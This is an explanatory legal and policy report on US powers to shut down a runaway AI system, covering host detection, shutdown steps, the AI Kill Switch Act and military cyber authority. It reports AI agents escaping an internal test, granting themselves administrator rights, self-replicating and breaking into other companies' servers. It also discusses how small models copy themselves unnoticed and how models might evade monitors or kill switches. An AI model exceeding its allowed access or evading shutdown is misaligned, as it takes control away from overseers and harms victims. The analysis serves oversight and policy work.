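The FBI needs a warrant to remove a runaway AI system from someone else's computer, but the company that owns the computer can turn the computer off without one. A developer can shut down a model it hosts within hours, and a cloud company can stop any machine it rents out. No federal law clearly lets the government order them to do so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced a shutdown by stretching its power over exports. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would give the government explicit power to order shutdowns, but as worded, it probably would not have covered the July 2026 break-in.

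### What a host can see

A large model is hard to copy or run without leaving traces that its host, the company whose computers it runs on, can see. For example, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. To run at a useful speed, the model also has to fit in the memory of its GPUs. A server with eight GPUs of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, and this model would fill nearly all of it.

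| Parameters | Size of the weights | Time to copy at 1 gigabit a second | GPUs needed (141 gigabytes each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 8 |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 gigabytes | 11 hours | 36 or more |

These figures assume that the connection runs at full speed and that nobody compresses the weights. Many data centers have faster connections, and at 10 gigabits a second the one-terabyte copy would take about 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the copying time and the memory, though quality usually drops somewhat. The GPU counts are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the requests it is processing.

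The argument is much weaker for small models. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop in November, and an earlier Qwen model of the same size copied itself in tests by Air and colleagues. Few people would notice a four-minute download, and nobody monitors the power use of a single laptop.

Companies that rent out servers track how many GPUs each customer uses and how much data goes in and out, at least for billing, and they can do this without reading the customer's files. Ordinary AI work also involves large models, so a sudden change in use is a better warning sign than heavy use alone. For example, a provider would have good reason to contact a customer whose account had hosted a dentist's website for three years, then rented eight GPUs at 3 a.m. and downloaded a terabyte from an unfamiliar address.

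When an agent operates remotely, as in July, the hosts of the machines it breaks into see only a small number of commands. The developer can see more because its servers must run the model for every step the agent takes.

### Stopping a model without an order

Anthropic provides the best evidence that a developer can act fast. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, it received a government letter about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and decided to disable both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both were offline within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI needed ten days in July to find and stop every version of its research model. It probably took longer because OpenAI had to search its research systems for unreleased versions, while Anthropic was closing two products whose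 entry points it knew.

Developers and cloud companies can take several steps short of that.

| Step | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key or login | Any agent that relies on it | Agents with other keys, or with their own copy of the weights |
| Suspend a customer's account | Every machine and key in the account | Copies in accounts at other companies |
| Disconnect a machine from the network | Its attacks on other machines, and any outside commands | Copies it has already made |
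| Stop the machine | The copy running on it | A startup script that relaunches the copy when someone restarts the machine |
| Turn off a hosted model for everyone | Every agent that depends on that service | Copies of the weights running elsewhere |

A provider would do better to disconnect the machine first, then save its memory and disks, and only then stop it. The machine's working memory may hold the agent's latest commands and the keys it has stolen, which are lost when the machine stops. Revoking keys one by one won't work for long if the agent can issue itself new ones, as OpenAI's agents could after they made themselves administrators.

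Companies don't need the government's permission to cut off a model. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer whose machines threaten other people's, and AI developers reserve similar rights over their models. The provider may still hesitate, because the account could belong to an innocent business that runs its payroll on the same machines. No federal law appears to require a cloud company to stop a machine just because a runaway AI system is on it. If the company does nothing, the FBI has to persuade it or go to court.

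### What a provider may tell the government

A cloud company faces fewer legal limits on turning off a customer's machine than on telling the FBI what was on it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or data storage services to the public from voluntarily giving the government a customer's messages, files or account records.

The act's emergency exception lets a provider disclose this information if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the disclosure can't wait. The FBI can ask for the information, but the provider decides whether to disclose it. An agent interfering with a hospital's equipment would clearly meet the test. An agent copying itself through the servers of accounting firms probably wouldn't, however fast it spread, unless there was some reason to think people would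 get hurt.

Two other exceptions might fill part of that gap. A provider may disclose what it needs to protect its own rights or property, which would help if the agent had attacked the provider itself. It may also disclose a customer's information with the customer's consent, which a business would probably give if it had just learned that an AI system was running up charges on its account.

The act's restriction on account records applies only to disclosure to the government. A cloud company may therefore give the name of a server's renter to a victim or another cloud company, as long as its contracts and other privacy laws allow it. The FBI would normally need a subpoena to get the same name.

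If a developer's own agents escape from its own test, the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law about email and data processing, wouldn't stop it from giving the FBI its logs, because there is no customer to protect. It is less clear whether the developer could share prompts from paying customers, because courts haven't settled how the act applies to AI services. A cautious lawyer would assume that it does apply.

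When no exception fits, the provider can save the data and wait for a warrant. It can also search its own systems for more copies of the model. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that does this on its own initiative, but if the FBI asked for the search, a judge might treat the company as acting for the government. The FBI might then be unable to use the evidence at trial. This is a reason for cloud companies to decide what they will look for, and when, before the FBI asks.

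### Checking who rents the servers

A provider that finds a suspicious account may not know who is behind it, and no federal rule in force appears to place a general requirement on US cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on identity checks in January 2024. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, it would have required US providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training an advanced model that could help with cyberattacks.

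The proposal relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. But Trump had also asked for customer checks in a January 2021 order. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

The proposed rule would have helped investigators identify some account holders, but it fits a runaway AI system poorly. Its identity checks covered only foreign customers, and its reports concerned people training new models, whereas a self-replicating system only needs to run an existing model. A system that had stolen a verified customer's login would pass the check. The rule would be more useful against a person who rented servers under a false name to release such a system on purpose.

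### The export order of June 2026

The government has forced a developer to take AI models offline once, over a cybersecurity concern rather than a loss of control. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to them. The department was worried about a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

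The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without the usual public rulemaking. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this letter cited two powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security and one to control items that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

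Both were legally questionable. When someone abroad uses a model over the internet, its weights stay on the developer's servers, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible but thinks it applies much better to the weights themselves than to ordinary use of the model.

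No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department kept the option of imposing the controls again.

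Commerce could try a similar order against a runaway AI system, and Anthropic's reaction suggests that a company would comply before contesting it. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not tell Anthropic to turn them off. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. In July, OpenAI was running its own agents on its own computers for an internal test, so an order about foreign customers would not have covered them.

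An order like this could even hinder the response. The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, and Rozenshtein points out that they might be the researchers who could fix the problem. The department took two weeks to exempt them, and then only for Mythos 5. Losing part of the engineering team for that long during an actual loss of control could be disastrous.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may be able to use only one-off private orders. This raises the question of whether another law would work better.

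### Other powers the government might try

A court injunction is the most ordinary option. The government's injunction power is a poor fit because it doesn't cover damage to computers. A victim could sue the developer and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days or even hours. A developer is easier to find and sue than the anonymous operators of a botnet. But the victim has to show that the developer is probably breaking some law, and intent would be hard to show in a claim under the CFAA. A negligence or nuisance claim might have a better chance.

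The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury. It has reached settlements that made companies delete models built with illegally collected data, but those cases took far longer than an emergency would allow. The FTC also has little background in national security.

If prosecutors have a warrant, they can ask the judge to make another company help carry it out under a very old law called the All Writs Act. The FBI tried this in 2015 and 2016 to get Apple's help with unlocking iPhones, and a judge in New York refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Asking a cloud company to disconnect one server is a much smaller request than asking Apple to defeat its own security, so a judge might well agree. But if the system had escaped by accident, prosecutors might not have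 a warrant.

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense, which Congress has defined broadly. The president can require companies to fill government orders first and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary. Under a broad reading, the allocation power might let officials take over the GPU servers that a runaway system was using and assign them to other work. Presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

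The Defense Production Act is about getting companies to supply things, whereas a shutdown order would make them stop. Critics made a similar point when Biden used the act to make AI companies report on their models. The 2024 memo finds that argument legally dubious, but it was defending a demand for information, which is much milder than a shutdown order. Courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a vast new power. Under the act's regulations, a company can normally refuse an order for a service it doesn't provide, although Commerce can override the refusal.

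The act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects them from antitrust suits for carrying those agreements out. This might be more useful than the act's more dramatic powers, because competing cloud companies could agree beforehand to share signs of a runaway system and disconnect its copies at the same time.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. A draft stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. The final law runs until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the extension probably ends then too. The administration was still using the act in October to try to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use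 the Defense Production Act*.

#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president, after declaring an emergency, block transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. A system that escaped from a California company and stayed on American servers wouldn't qualify. The law also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count as the latter.

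IEEPA would be more useful if a foreign cloud company refused to remove copies from its servers. The president could forbid American companies to do business with that company, which might persuade it to comply, but this would probably take days or weeks. Courts may also read the law narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA doesn't let the president impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

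#### Section 706 of the Communications Act

On paper, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the president the power to shut down an AI system. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can close radio stations, as well as devices that emit electromagnetic radiation at certain frequencies and could help with navigation from more than five miles away. Computers emit radiation, and the 2024 memo says the definition could arguably cover most servers, but that courts would probably not accept this. GPUs also seem unlikely to meet the navigation condition.

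A separate part of the section lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" (U.S. Code, 2010), which sounds more like a data center's internet connection. This requires a state or threat of war, and the power ends no later than six months after the threat does. An American company's accident is not a threat of war, but officials might proclaim one if they mistakenly thought China was responsible. RAND's researchers worried about that mistake in the Robot Insurgency exercise.

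Closing a whole facility would also cut off everyone else who used it, including hospitals and perhaps the people responding to the incident. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* requires the government to compensate owners when it takes over their radio stations or devices. Section 706 might make sense if a system had taken over an entire data center and its owner couldn't get back in, but it is far too broad for one infected server.

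None of these laws is a dependable basis for ordering a shutdown. Officials usually wouldn't need an order, since a company that knows its AI system is attacking people has strong reasons to stop it. Rozenshtein notes that the possibility of an order can be enough to get a company to cooperate. Legal power matters most when the company disputes the facts, as Anthropic did in June, or wants to keep a profitable model running while it investigates.

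### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. The details below come from the bill's text.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other noncommercial uses are exempt. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

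Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system or switching its users to an earlier version. Companies would have to report any of these covered incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
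- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends to do or is doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last of these could include a model changing safety restrictions or accessing its own weights without permission. It requires no minimum amount of harm, so the bill is much broader than the state reporting laws.

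After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that a covered incident had occurred. DHS could then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to save the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this, with an inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

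| Step or penalty | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Penalty for most violations | Up to $2 million a day |
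| Penalty for violating the emergency-order rules | Up to $20 million a day |

The company must obey the order while its request for reconsideration is pending. This is sensible in a fast-moving incident but harmful if DHS has made a mistake. DHS can impose financial penalties only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so they can't stop a model that a company refuses to turn off. To force a shutdown, the Secretary would have to ask the Attorney General to go to court.

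DHS can give the order only to the covered company involved in the incident. If a system had copied itself onto rented servers, DHS could order its developer to shut down the original, but the bill doesn't let DHS order the cloud companies to stop the copies. DHS also couldn't issue an order until an incident had occurred, although an attempt to hide from a monitoring tool would count as one.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July break-in

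Lieu and Moran presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but most or all of it was drafted earlier. A version on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before OpenAI knew about the attack. That may explain why the text fits the case so badly.

The agents' behavior fits the description of a loss-of-control scenario quite well, since they broke out of their restrictions to pursue a goal OpenAI hadn't intended. But a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

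DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could then rely on the words "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill treats red-teaming as the kind of structured testing that has a controlled environment, so other kinds presumably don't need one. DHS's best reply would be that nobody had arranged a test on Hugging Face's computers, so whatever happened there was outside OpenAI's test. That is a fair reading, and a judge might prefer it to one that excuses any attack that started in a test. Still, a company could in good faith read the bill the other way and decide not to report.

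The bill's coverage rules are a second obstacle. OpenAI didn't offer the unreleased research model behind most of the hacking to anyone outside the company or earn anything from it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes this problem. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale in 2026, but read literally, the bill's revenue test applies to 2025, when the model earned nothing. CISA could, and would need to, treat all the versions behind ChatGPT as one system, because otherwise every new model would be exempt until at least the following January.

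OpenAI would therefore have had two good arguments that the bill didn't apply, either of which would have been enough. Even if both had failed, the bill's 15-day deadline would have fallen well after OpenAI's own announcement. The power to inspect might have helped more, because an outside check might have found the last version of the research model sooner.

Congress could fix most of this by ending the exclusion for testing as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test, and by extending the bill to powerful models that a company uses only internally. Companies could still provoke dangerous behavior inside a properly closed environment. Such testing is worth protecting because it is how they find dangerous behavior before customers do.

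### The argument over the bill

The main argument for the bill is that nothing now guarantees a developer can turn its own model off. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, calls this a gap in the law. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also complains in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. Anthropic, the company Commerce used that law against, agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a clear and fair process set out in law.

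Supporters don't think the bill would slow AI development. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it wouldn't affect how companies build their models. That seems mostly right, because the bill has no licensing or approval stage. A company would mainly need to build and test its shutdown controls, which any careful developer should want anyway.

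Some conservatives think the power itself is dangerous. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, warns that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". The bill sets conditions, including consultation, a proportionate response and court review, but it defines a loss-of-control scenario loosely enough to give the Secretary a lot of discretion. AI agents pursue unintended goals fairly often, usually in trivial ways, and a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find an example. The company's main protection would then be the proportionality requirement, and the company might have to stay offline until a court applied that requirement. The Trump administration's feud with Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes this worry more than theoretical.

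A shutdown would also hurt people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this problem for businesses. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, reports that hospitals and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline without warning in June. The bill partly addresses this problem by directing CISA to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure. Customers could protect themselves better by making sure anything important also works with another company's model.

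Maldonado wants Congress to create a shutdown power that requires written notice, time for the company to fix the problem, and a right of appeal. The bill includes the appeal but not the warning period. Maldonado also thinks that before using the power, the government should have to show that the dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models. That requirement makes sense for a case like June's, where the worry was what users might do with the model, but much less sense for a runaway system, because an agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers needs to be stopped whether or not another model could do the same.

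Others doubt that a kill switch would work. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still depend on companies to cooperate, and that future models might learn to get around the switch. The second objection is a reason to put the controls where the model can't reach them, such as on separate machines that cut its power or network connection. The bill doesn't require this, though CISA could include it in its rules. Lieu accepts that the bill as written doesn't cover open-weight models.

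CISA's capacity may be the more immediate problem. It has lost nearly a third of its staff, and the bill would give it 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies, then require it to judge incidents and inspect shutdowns. Inspectors who couldn't tell whether a model was really off would have to rely on the developer's word.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its chances could improve in the new Congress, because Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats control.

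The larger dispute over state AI laws could also delay the bill. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding their own rules on incident reporting and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan proposed in November to let states keep stronger rules, but hadn't published new bill text. Lieu says federal standards should be a minimum and that he would reject a bill that made them the maximum. If leaders combine these issues in one package, the shutdown power may have to wait for agreement on questions that have little to do with emergencies.

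## What NSA and Cyber Command may do at home and abroad

NSA can watch copies of a runaway AI system on foreign computers if it has a foreign intelligence reason, and Cyber Command can disable them with the president's approval. Inside the United States, both are mostly limited to defending government systems and helping the FBI and CISA on request. Many of the relevant laws were written for attacks by a foreign government, group or person, so it is unclear how they apply to an AI system that nobody controls.

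### Two bodies with one leader

NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects national security systems, including those that carry classified information or military commands. Cyber Command is part of the armed forces and takes orders from the president through the Secretary of Defense. Its Cyber National Mission Force tracks attackers, evicts them from US networks and, if the president orders it, strikes back, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*.

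Rudd now leads both NSA and Cyber Command. His career has been largely in special operations and joint commands, according to Defense One (2026). NSA had lacked a permanent director since President Trump fired the previous one in 2025 (Newsday, 2026).

NSA and Cyber Command share a leader, which should save time because the person who hears that NSA has found a copy of the AI can also tell Cyber Command to prepare an operation against it. But their legal powers are separate, and NSA's power to collect intelligence from a foreign server doesn't allow it to wipe that server.

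### Whether NSA can target an AI system

NSA's main authority for spying abroad is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents have amended. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists. An AI system that escaped from a California company does not fit any of these categories.

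NSA would still have a lawful reason to investigate in most cases. While nobody knows who is behind an attack, finding out whether a foreign government is responsible is ordinary intelligence work. If a copy of the AI were running on a Chinese military computer, NSA could study what the Chinese military was doing with it. The reason would be weakest if the copy were on a forgotten foreign server and the developer had already admitted to an accident. Government lawyers could argue that the server's owner is a foreign person whose machine is attacking Americans, but there is no public ruling on whether that is enough.

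The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers most intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Before issuing an ordinary FISA order, a special court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Foreign powers include foreign governments, terrorist groups and some other organizations, but not a runaway AI system with no foreign sponsor. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve surveillance for up to seven days before the court rules, but the target must still be a foreign power or its agent.

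Section 702 of FISA is more flexible. It lets NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of American companies, under rules that the court reviews every year. NSA doesn't need a separate court order for each target, but each target must be a person. FISA's definition of a person includes an "entity", and a lawyer might try to stretch that word to cover an AI system. Targeting the foreign customer who rents the server would be legally safer. Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026, unless Congress renewed it, according to questions the Senate Armed Services Committee sent Rudd.

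NSA may also pick up information about the American developer while it monitors copies of the AI abroad. The rules that limit what NSA can keep and share about Americans also apply to American companies, so NSA could be slower to share that information with other agencies.

### What help NSA can give the FBI and CISA

Executive Order 12333 lets NSA provide equipment, technical knowledge and experts to other federal agencies, though a general counsel must approve each use of experts. If the FBI obtained a copy of the AI system from a victim, NSA specialists could work out how it communicates and compare that with traffic they saw overseas. NSA could then tell the FBI and CISA which network addresses to look for, as long as it protected its sources.

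Another law lets NSA collect information abroad at the FBI's request, even if the FBI wants it for a prosecution. That law covers "individuals" who aren't Americans. It would help more with finding a foreigner who had released the system than with finding the system itself.

NSA can give orders only over national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), signed on June 12, allows NSA's director to issue an emergency directive telling an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect such a system, including one run by a contractor. The director can issue the directive in response to any substantial threat, so NSA wouldn't need to show that a foreign hacker was involved. This power doesn't cover private companies' own networks, and CISA remains responsible for ordinary civilian agencies' networks.

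NSPM-12 also calls for new standards on reporting incidents that affect national security systems. If each office took all its allotted time, agencies would have until about December 9, 2026, to adopt them.

### Cyber Command's authority abroad

The main law on military cyber operations is section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It directs the Secretary of Defense to conduct operations "when appropriately authorized" to defend the United States and its allies, "including in response to" attacks by a foreign power. The word "including" makes an attack by a foreign power an example rather than a requirement. An operation against AI copies that were attacking American hospitals from foreign servers therefore seems to fall within section 394, even if no foreign government was involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*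 cites a similarly broad law for fiscal year 2012, which affirms that the military may conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction to defend the nation, its allies and its interests.

Section 394 also settles whether secret military cyber operations need a formal finding by the president. Chesney (2018) explains in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* that officials elsewhere in the government had argued that such operations outside war zones might be covert actions, which require a finding. The Pentagon then had to limit itself to operations it could carry out openly. In 2018 Congress declared that secret military cyber operations count as traditional military activities, which don't need a finding. Secrecy could be useful against an AI system that might move its copies if it noticed an attempt to remove them.

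Congress has passed three narrower laws about particular opponents.

| Law | Whom it covers | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Russia, China, North Korea and Iran | The president and the Secretary of Defense determine that one of them is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks on the US government or people |
| 2022 | Any foreign power | The president determines that it is conducting such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure |
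| 2023 | Mexican criminal organizations | They are smuggling drugs, people or weapons, or committing other crimes, across the southern border |

The 2018 law authorizes Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt and deter the attacks. The law wouldn't apply just because a copy was running in Iran, since Iran itself would have to be conducting the campaign. If Iranian officials found the copy and directed it at American power companies, that might well meet the condition.

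A president might act against a runaway AI system even without a similar law. Chesney notes that presidents claim broad constitutional power to order limited military action without Congress, so the 2018 law was arguably unnecessary. Its value was largely political, because Congress used it to tell the president that it wanted a stronger response. In the 2023 law, Congress named a target that isn't a government, and it could do the same for AI systems that nobody controls.

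### How presidents approve cyber operations

Under a directive that President Obama signed in 2012, a cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences" needed the president's specific approval. The text published by the National Security Archive defines these consequences as loss of life, retaliation against the United States, or serious damage to property, foreign policy or the economy. Wiping one rented server probably wouldn't meet that definition unless a hospital also depended on the server.

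President Trump replaced that directive in 2018 with the classified NSPM-13. It lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for urgent operations, according to a speech by the Pentagon's top lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate staff member, said decisions came very slowly before the change. Sean Plankey, who worked on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, said people often wrongly assume that NSPM-13 lets the Pentagon act alone.

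Officials have argued ever since about how much say other departments should have. In 2022 the Biden administration agreed to give the State Department a larger role in deciding whether to warn a country before American forces enter computers on its territory. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former general counsel, told CyberScoop that sending each case to the White House would defeat the purpose of delegating. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, thought riskier operations needed broader and more senior review. He wanted officials to consider whether another country would see an operation as a violation of its sovereignty, and whether it might copy it.

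Both arguments are stronger when the target is a self-replicating AI system. Corn's concern about delay matters more because a copy may move before a committee meets. But copies may also be on computers in many uninvolved countries, so officials would take the diplomatic risk Daniel describes with each country.

Existing delegations of authority may not cover such a system. Within 15 days of the Secretary approving a plan under delegated powers, the Pentagon must send Congress a list of the countries where it may use them. If officials wrote those plans for Russian or Chinese hackers, an operation against a copy of the system in Brazil might need new approval. Congress also gets written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation, so this requirement wouldn't delay the response.

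### What the military may do inside the United States

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Sections 271 to 275 of Title 10 describe some of the help that the military can give police:

- Section 271 lets it share information it collects during normal operations.
- Section 272 covers lending equipment and facilities.
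- Section 273 covers training and expert advice.
- Section 274 lets military staff maintain equipment and, within limits, operate it.
- Section 275 requires rules that keep service members from taking a direct part in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activities, unless another law permits it.

Some consequences of these laws for a runaway AI system are well settled.

| Action inside the United States | Legal position |
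|---|---|
| Cyber Command removes a copy from a military network | Settled: allowed |
| Cyber Command gives the FBI technical advice or lends it equipment | Settled: allowed |
| Cyber Command helps a company that has agreed, after CISA asks for support | Mostly settled: allowed if the Secretary of Defense approves and the work isn't law enforcement |
| Cyber Command helps the FBI carry out a remote search warrant | Disputed: advice is fine, but sending the deletion command might be direct participation |
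| Cyber Command deletes a copy from a company's machine without its consent or a warrant | Very doubtful, except perhaps in an extreme emergency |

The disputed cases depend partly on whether deleting an AI system counts as enforcing the law. If nobody has committed a crime, the military could say it is repairing computers, much as soldiers might repair a levee. Courts have often asked whether the military was using compulsory power over civilians. Entering a computer against its owner's will would be hard to describe as anything else, and the Fourth Amendment would apply whatever the military called it. The exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) names law enforcement and intelligence agencies but not military commands.

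The Posse Comitatus Act refers to the armed services, so it is less clear how it applies to NSA's civilian employees. In practice, the intelligence rules already keep most of them from taking part in domestic searches.

#### Support on request

The military usually gets involved when a civilian agency asks for its help. CISA might request a Cyber Command team if a runaway system had reached more power companies than CISA's own staff could help. Pentagon officials would then consider whether the request was legal, what it would cost, and whether it would leave military networks exposed. The Secretary of Defense or a delegate would decide. CISA would still coordinate the help for victims, and each company would have to agree to give the team access.

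Military commanders can sometimes respond to a local request for help without waiting for approval if they need to save lives or prevent great property damage. This rule would be easier to apply to a flood near a base than to a power company's network hundreds of miles away.

In a 2018 law, Congress ordered a pilot program to model cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, partly to help the Pentagon respond better to requests for support. The program drew on exercises with the cities of New York and Houston.

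Governors in some states can also use National Guard cyber units, because the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover Guard members under state command. Virginia's governor, for example, could send one to a local data center that wanted help, without asking the Pentagon.

#### The Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act is the main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets the president use troops at home if a state asks for help against an insurrection, or if rebellion or "unlawful obstructions" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. A president might argue that an AI system was such an obstruction if it had disabled police and court computers across a state.

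The rest of the Insurrection Act fits an AI system badly. Before using troops, the president must order the insurgents to disperse and go home within a limited time, which makes sense only if they are people. Courts have traditionally given presidents broad discretion to decide when the act applies, so a judge might not block its use. But the act doesn't suspend the Fourth Amendment, so soldiers would still need a warrant or a recognized exception to search private computers.

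### Identical copies on three servers

Suppose a developer accidentally loses control of an AI system and reports it. Investigators find one copy in a private data center in Virginia, another on a German company's cloud server, and a third on a server in a hostile state. All three are running the same files and attacking American companies. The times below are rough estimates, because the government doesn't publish how long it takes to approve cyber operations.

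| | Virginia | Germany | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may observe | The owner, and the FBI with consent or a court order | The provider and German authorities, who can share what they find | NSA, if it has a foreign intelligence reason |
| Who may disable | The owner, or the FBI with a warrant | The provider or German authorities | The state itself, or Cyber Command |
| Whose consent or approval | The owner's or a judge's | The provider's or Germany's | The president's, or the Secretary of Defense's under delegated powers |
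| Likely time | Minutes to hours if the owner agrees; days or longer if not | Hours if the provider agrees; days to weeks through the authorities | Hours at best; weeks or more if Cyber Command has no way in |

If the data center is in Virginia, its owner can turn the machine off. If the owner refuses, the FBI may not be able to get a warrant, because an accidental escape may not be a crime. Cyber Command's technical skill doesn't give it the authority to step in. If the data center were running a military system, though, Cyber Command could act on that system itself.

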